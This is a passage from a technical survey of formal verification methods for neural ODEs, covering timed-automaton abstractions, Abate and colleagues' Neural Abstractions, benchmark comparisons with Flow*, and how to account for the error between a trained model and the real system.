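The clocks also remove some paths that no solution follows. Suppose the field is (1, 0.1) everywhere, so that solutions move right ten times as fast as they move up. Every cell has an edge to the right and an edge upwards, so the graph allows a path straight up. Smaller cells don't remove this path, because they have the same two edges. With square cells 0.25 wide, a solution that enters a row from below takes 2.5 time units to cross the row but stays in each cell for at most 0.25. The timed automaton records both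 limits, so a path has to pass through about ten cells of the row before it can go up again.

Carter and Navarro-López explain why this may still not be enough:

- If solutions spiral inwards, the automaton may allow a path to circle through the outer cells forever.
- If fᵢ changes sign on a face, edges lead both ways across it, and a path can switch between the two cells indefinitely without any time passing.
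- If every component of f is 0 somewhere in a cell, the leaving time has no finite bound, even if all solutions leave.

The third problem sometimes has a simple solution. On the unit square, each component of f(x, y) = (x, 1 − x) is zero somewhere, but x + y increases at rate 1. Since x + y ranges from 0 to 2 in the square, every solution leaves within two time units. A network verifier can search for such a direction by bounding a weighted sum of the network's outputs. The published method does not include this step.

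According to Carter and Navarro-López, the timed automaton in theory approaches the true dynamics as the grid becomes finer, but arbitrary cuts may require a huge or even infinite number of cells. They therefore use the dynamics to choose the cuts. Their method applies to linear systems in which each coordinate would decay on its own and has a velocity that depends only on itself and later coordinates. The last coordinate always moves towards 0, so it can cross each cut in only one direction. If paths can likewise cross each face of every cell in only one direction, and the leaving time is finite for every cell except the one containing the equilibrium, every path ends in the equilibrium's cell. Few trained networks have the triangular structure that this method assumes, in which coordinates depend only on themselves and later ones.

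Other methods replace the straight cuts. *Verification of continuous dynamical systems by timed automata* forms its cells from level sets of Lyapunov functions, which decrease along solutions, so solutions cross each boundary in only one direction. Battista and Tonetta (2025), in *Deriving Liveness Properties of Hybrid Systems from Reachable Sets and Lyapunov-like Certificates*, automatically combine Lyapunov functions, reachability analysis and a discrete abstraction. For a neural ODE, the builder would first have to find such a function and prove that it decreases along solutions.

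### A neural ODE as the abstraction

A published method already turns ReLU neural ODEs into automata with finitely many modes, but its purpose is different. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023), in *Neural Abstractions*, start from a known system dx/dt = g(x) that is hard to verify. They train a ReLU network f to approximate g and prove a bound ε on the error:

‖g(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε for every x in the domain.

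The abstraction is the neural ODE with a disturbance,

dx/dt = f(x) + d, with ‖d‖ ≤ ε,

where d may change at any moment. Every solution of the known system is also a solution of this one, as one can see by taking d to be g(x) − f(x). If no solution of the neural ODE with disturbance is unsafe, neither is any solution of the known system. The theorem covers solutions only while they remain in the domain, so a proof for all solutions also needs an argument about leaving it, like the outside node in a graph.

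To find f, a training program fits the network to sampled values of g. The solver dReal then searches the whole domain for a state where the error exceeds the bound. If it finds one, the program adds that state and others near it to the training data, and the process repeats. If dReal proves that no such state exists, the bound holds throughout the domain.

The next step fixes whether each hidden neuron outputs 0 or passes on its input. Each combination of these choices selects a polyhedron, possibly empty, in which f is a linear function plus a constant. Each nonempty polyhedron becomes one mode of a hybrid automaton, a graph whose nodes each have their own differential equation. The network in the paper's jet engine example has 26 hidden neurons, which gives about 67 million combinations, but only eight modes. The program finds the modes by fixing one neuron at a time and abandoning combinations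 that become impossible.

For the transitions, Abate and colleagues give the face rule, which connects two modes if their polyhedra share a face and the dynamics point through it somewhere. In practice, they use a faster test that connects any two modes whose polyhedra share a vertex. The resulting finite graph would be useless on its own, because a search could get from any mode to any other. The abstraction works because the automaton also keeps the continuous state. SpaceEx, a verifier for hybrid automata with linear dynamics, computes flowpipes through the modes and follows a transition only if the flowpipe reaches the next polyhedron.

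The method therefore doesn't produce a finite abstraction consisting only of cells and edges. Its safety proofs also cover only a fixed time horizon, unlike proofs from a finite graph.

### Benchmarks against Flow*

Abate and colleagues compared their method with Flow* on six systems with one to three state variables. The times are in seconds, and those for Neural Abstractions include training and certification.

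| System | Horizon | Flow* | Neural Abstractions | Modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jet engine | 1.5 | 1.3 | 215 | 8 |
| Steam governor | 2.0 | 62 | 219 | 29 |
| Exponential | 1.0 | failed after 1,034 | 308 | 12 |
| Water tank | 2.0 | failed | 49 | 6 |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | 1.4 | failed | 19 | 12 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | 1.5 | failed | 59 | 32 |

Flow* was much faster on the two systems that both tools could verify. The last three systems are non-Lipschitz and contain roots whose derivatives become infinite, which Taylor models cannot handle. The paper's discussion mentions only two such failures, but the results list three.

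The disturbance allows a Lipschitz network to cover these systems. In the √|x| example, the root rises more steeply near 0 than any Lipschitz function can, so if f stays within ε of the root everywhere, f(0) + ε must be positive. With the disturbance, the face rule then adds the edge across 0 that it missed before.

Certification took 194 of the 215 seconds on the jet engine, while SpaceEx needed only 1.8. Both steps limit the size of the problems, because dReal performs poorly on complex formulas in many variables and SpaceEx on systems with many modes.

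Training the network also chooses the shapes of the regions, which reduces the number of modes. On the jet engine, a regular mesh of 128 triangles had an error bound of 0.083, while networks with 61 regions on average had a bound of 0.058. On the exponential system, the bound was 0.86 with 128 triangles and 0.15 with about 75 network regions. The network averages include only successful runs. With the smallest network on the exponential system, half the runs failed to reach an error of 0.5 within 300 seconds.

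### Efficiency against precision

A less precise abstraction may be easier to analyse. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (Edwards, Giacobbe and Abate, 2023) compares three types of network. The verifier is PHAVer for networks with a constant velocity in each region, SpaceEx for ReLU networks, and Flow* for sigmoid networks, which give a single smooth equation.

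One of the test systems, NODE1, is a neural ODE with two state variables and three hidden layers of tanh neurons. Edwards and colleagues trained it on data from another two-dimensional model and then abstracted it with each type of network, so both the original system and its abstractions are neural ODEs. The table gives averages over ten runs, with times in seconds and flowpipes computed over one time unit. The error is the sum of the error bounds across the coordinates.

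| System | Type | Error | Modes | Total time | Flowpipe time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Lipschitz 2 | constant | 1.97 | 73 | 33 | 16 |
| | ReLU | 0.12 | 24 | 86 | 4.4 |
| | sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 368 | 266 |
| NODE1 | constant | 1.83 | 63 | 70 | 1.6 |
| | ReLU | 0.20 | 6 | 18 | 0.04 |
| | sigmoid | 0.20 | 1 | 127 | 77 |

Edwards and colleagues write that constant velocities generally make flowpipes much faster to compute in low dimensions. Their average times show this speedup over sigmoid networks, but over ReLU networks on only two of the five systems where they tested both. Constant velocities have a larger error, which widens the flowpipe so that it enters more modes. ReLU networks were the best compromise on NODE1, and Edwards and colleagues used only ReLU networks for their largest system, which has six variables. That system took 426 seconds on average, excluding three runs that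 exceeded the half-hour limit.

They also computed a separate error bound for each mode. On Non-Lipschitz 2, this cut the average error of the ReLU abstraction from 0.14 to 0.07 and raised the number of successful SpaceEx runs from three to six out of ten.

Running Flow* directly on NODE1 took 205 seconds. Using the ReLU abstraction took 18 seconds, almost all of it to train and certify the abstraction, which can be reused for other starting sets. One could therefore build a graph with a fixed sampling period by abstracting the trained neural ODE once and then running SpaceEx from each cell, although nobody seems to have tried this. At 0.04 seconds per run, 10,000 cells would take about seven minutes, compared with almost 24 days for 10,000 Flow* runs of 205 seconds. The seven-minute estimate is optimistic if the cells are large enough to overlap several modes. The end sets would also be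 wider, because an error of 0.20 can shift a state by about that much in one time unit, even if the flow does not magnify it.

Applying the face rule directly to the trained network avoids this extra error. An intermediate abstraction is useful for that rule only if the trained network is too large to bound.

### The error between the model and the real system

The same disturbance can account for the difference between a trained neural ODE and the real system, so that a graph built from the model also applies to the real system. Suppose f is the trained field, g is the real one, and |gᵢ − fᵢ| is at most εᵢ. The builder then omits the upward edge only if fᵢ + εᵢ is at most 0 on the whole face, and the downward edge only if fᵢ − εᵢ is at least 0 there. To bound a leaving time, the builder subtracts εᵢ from the minimum speed. In a graph with a fixed period, εᵢ replaces the disturbance w in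 Reissig and colleagues' growth bound.

Suppose the real system in the one-neuron example is dx/dt = −tanh x − 0.1. Its solutions settle near −0.1, whereas the model's graph proves that no solution of the model starting in [1, 1.25] falls below 0. If the set [−0.09, −0.05] is unsafe, the model is proved safe from these starting points, but the real system enters the unsafe set.

With ε = 0.1, the velocity at x = 0 may lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, so the graph gets edges both ways between [0, 0.25] and [−0.25, 0], and the search now reaches the unsafe set. At x = −0.25, the velocity is at least 0.14, so the graph still proves that the real system never falls below −0.25. The bound on the time to reach [0, 0.25] rises from 2.29 to 3.27. If ε is greater than 0.964, the graph has edges both ways across every face, including the faces that border the outside node, so it can't be used to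 prove anything about the real system.

A graph built without ε therefore gives no guarantee about the real system, however accurate its enclosures are.

The difficulty is finding ε. Abate and colleagues can certify their bound because they have a formula for g. Someone who trains a dynamics model usually has only measurements, and a small error on test data doesn't limit the error at other states. Bounding the error at those states requires a further assumption, such as a Lipschitz constant for the difference g − f. If exact velocity measurements are available at the centres of cubes 0.1 wide, no state is more than 0.05 from a measurement in the max norm. If the Lipschitz constant is 1 in that norm, the largest measured error plus 0.05 is a valid ε. Covering a unit cube this way requires 100 measurements in two dimensions and 10¹² in twelve. The Lipschitz constant also remains an assumption,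 because the system's equation is unknown.
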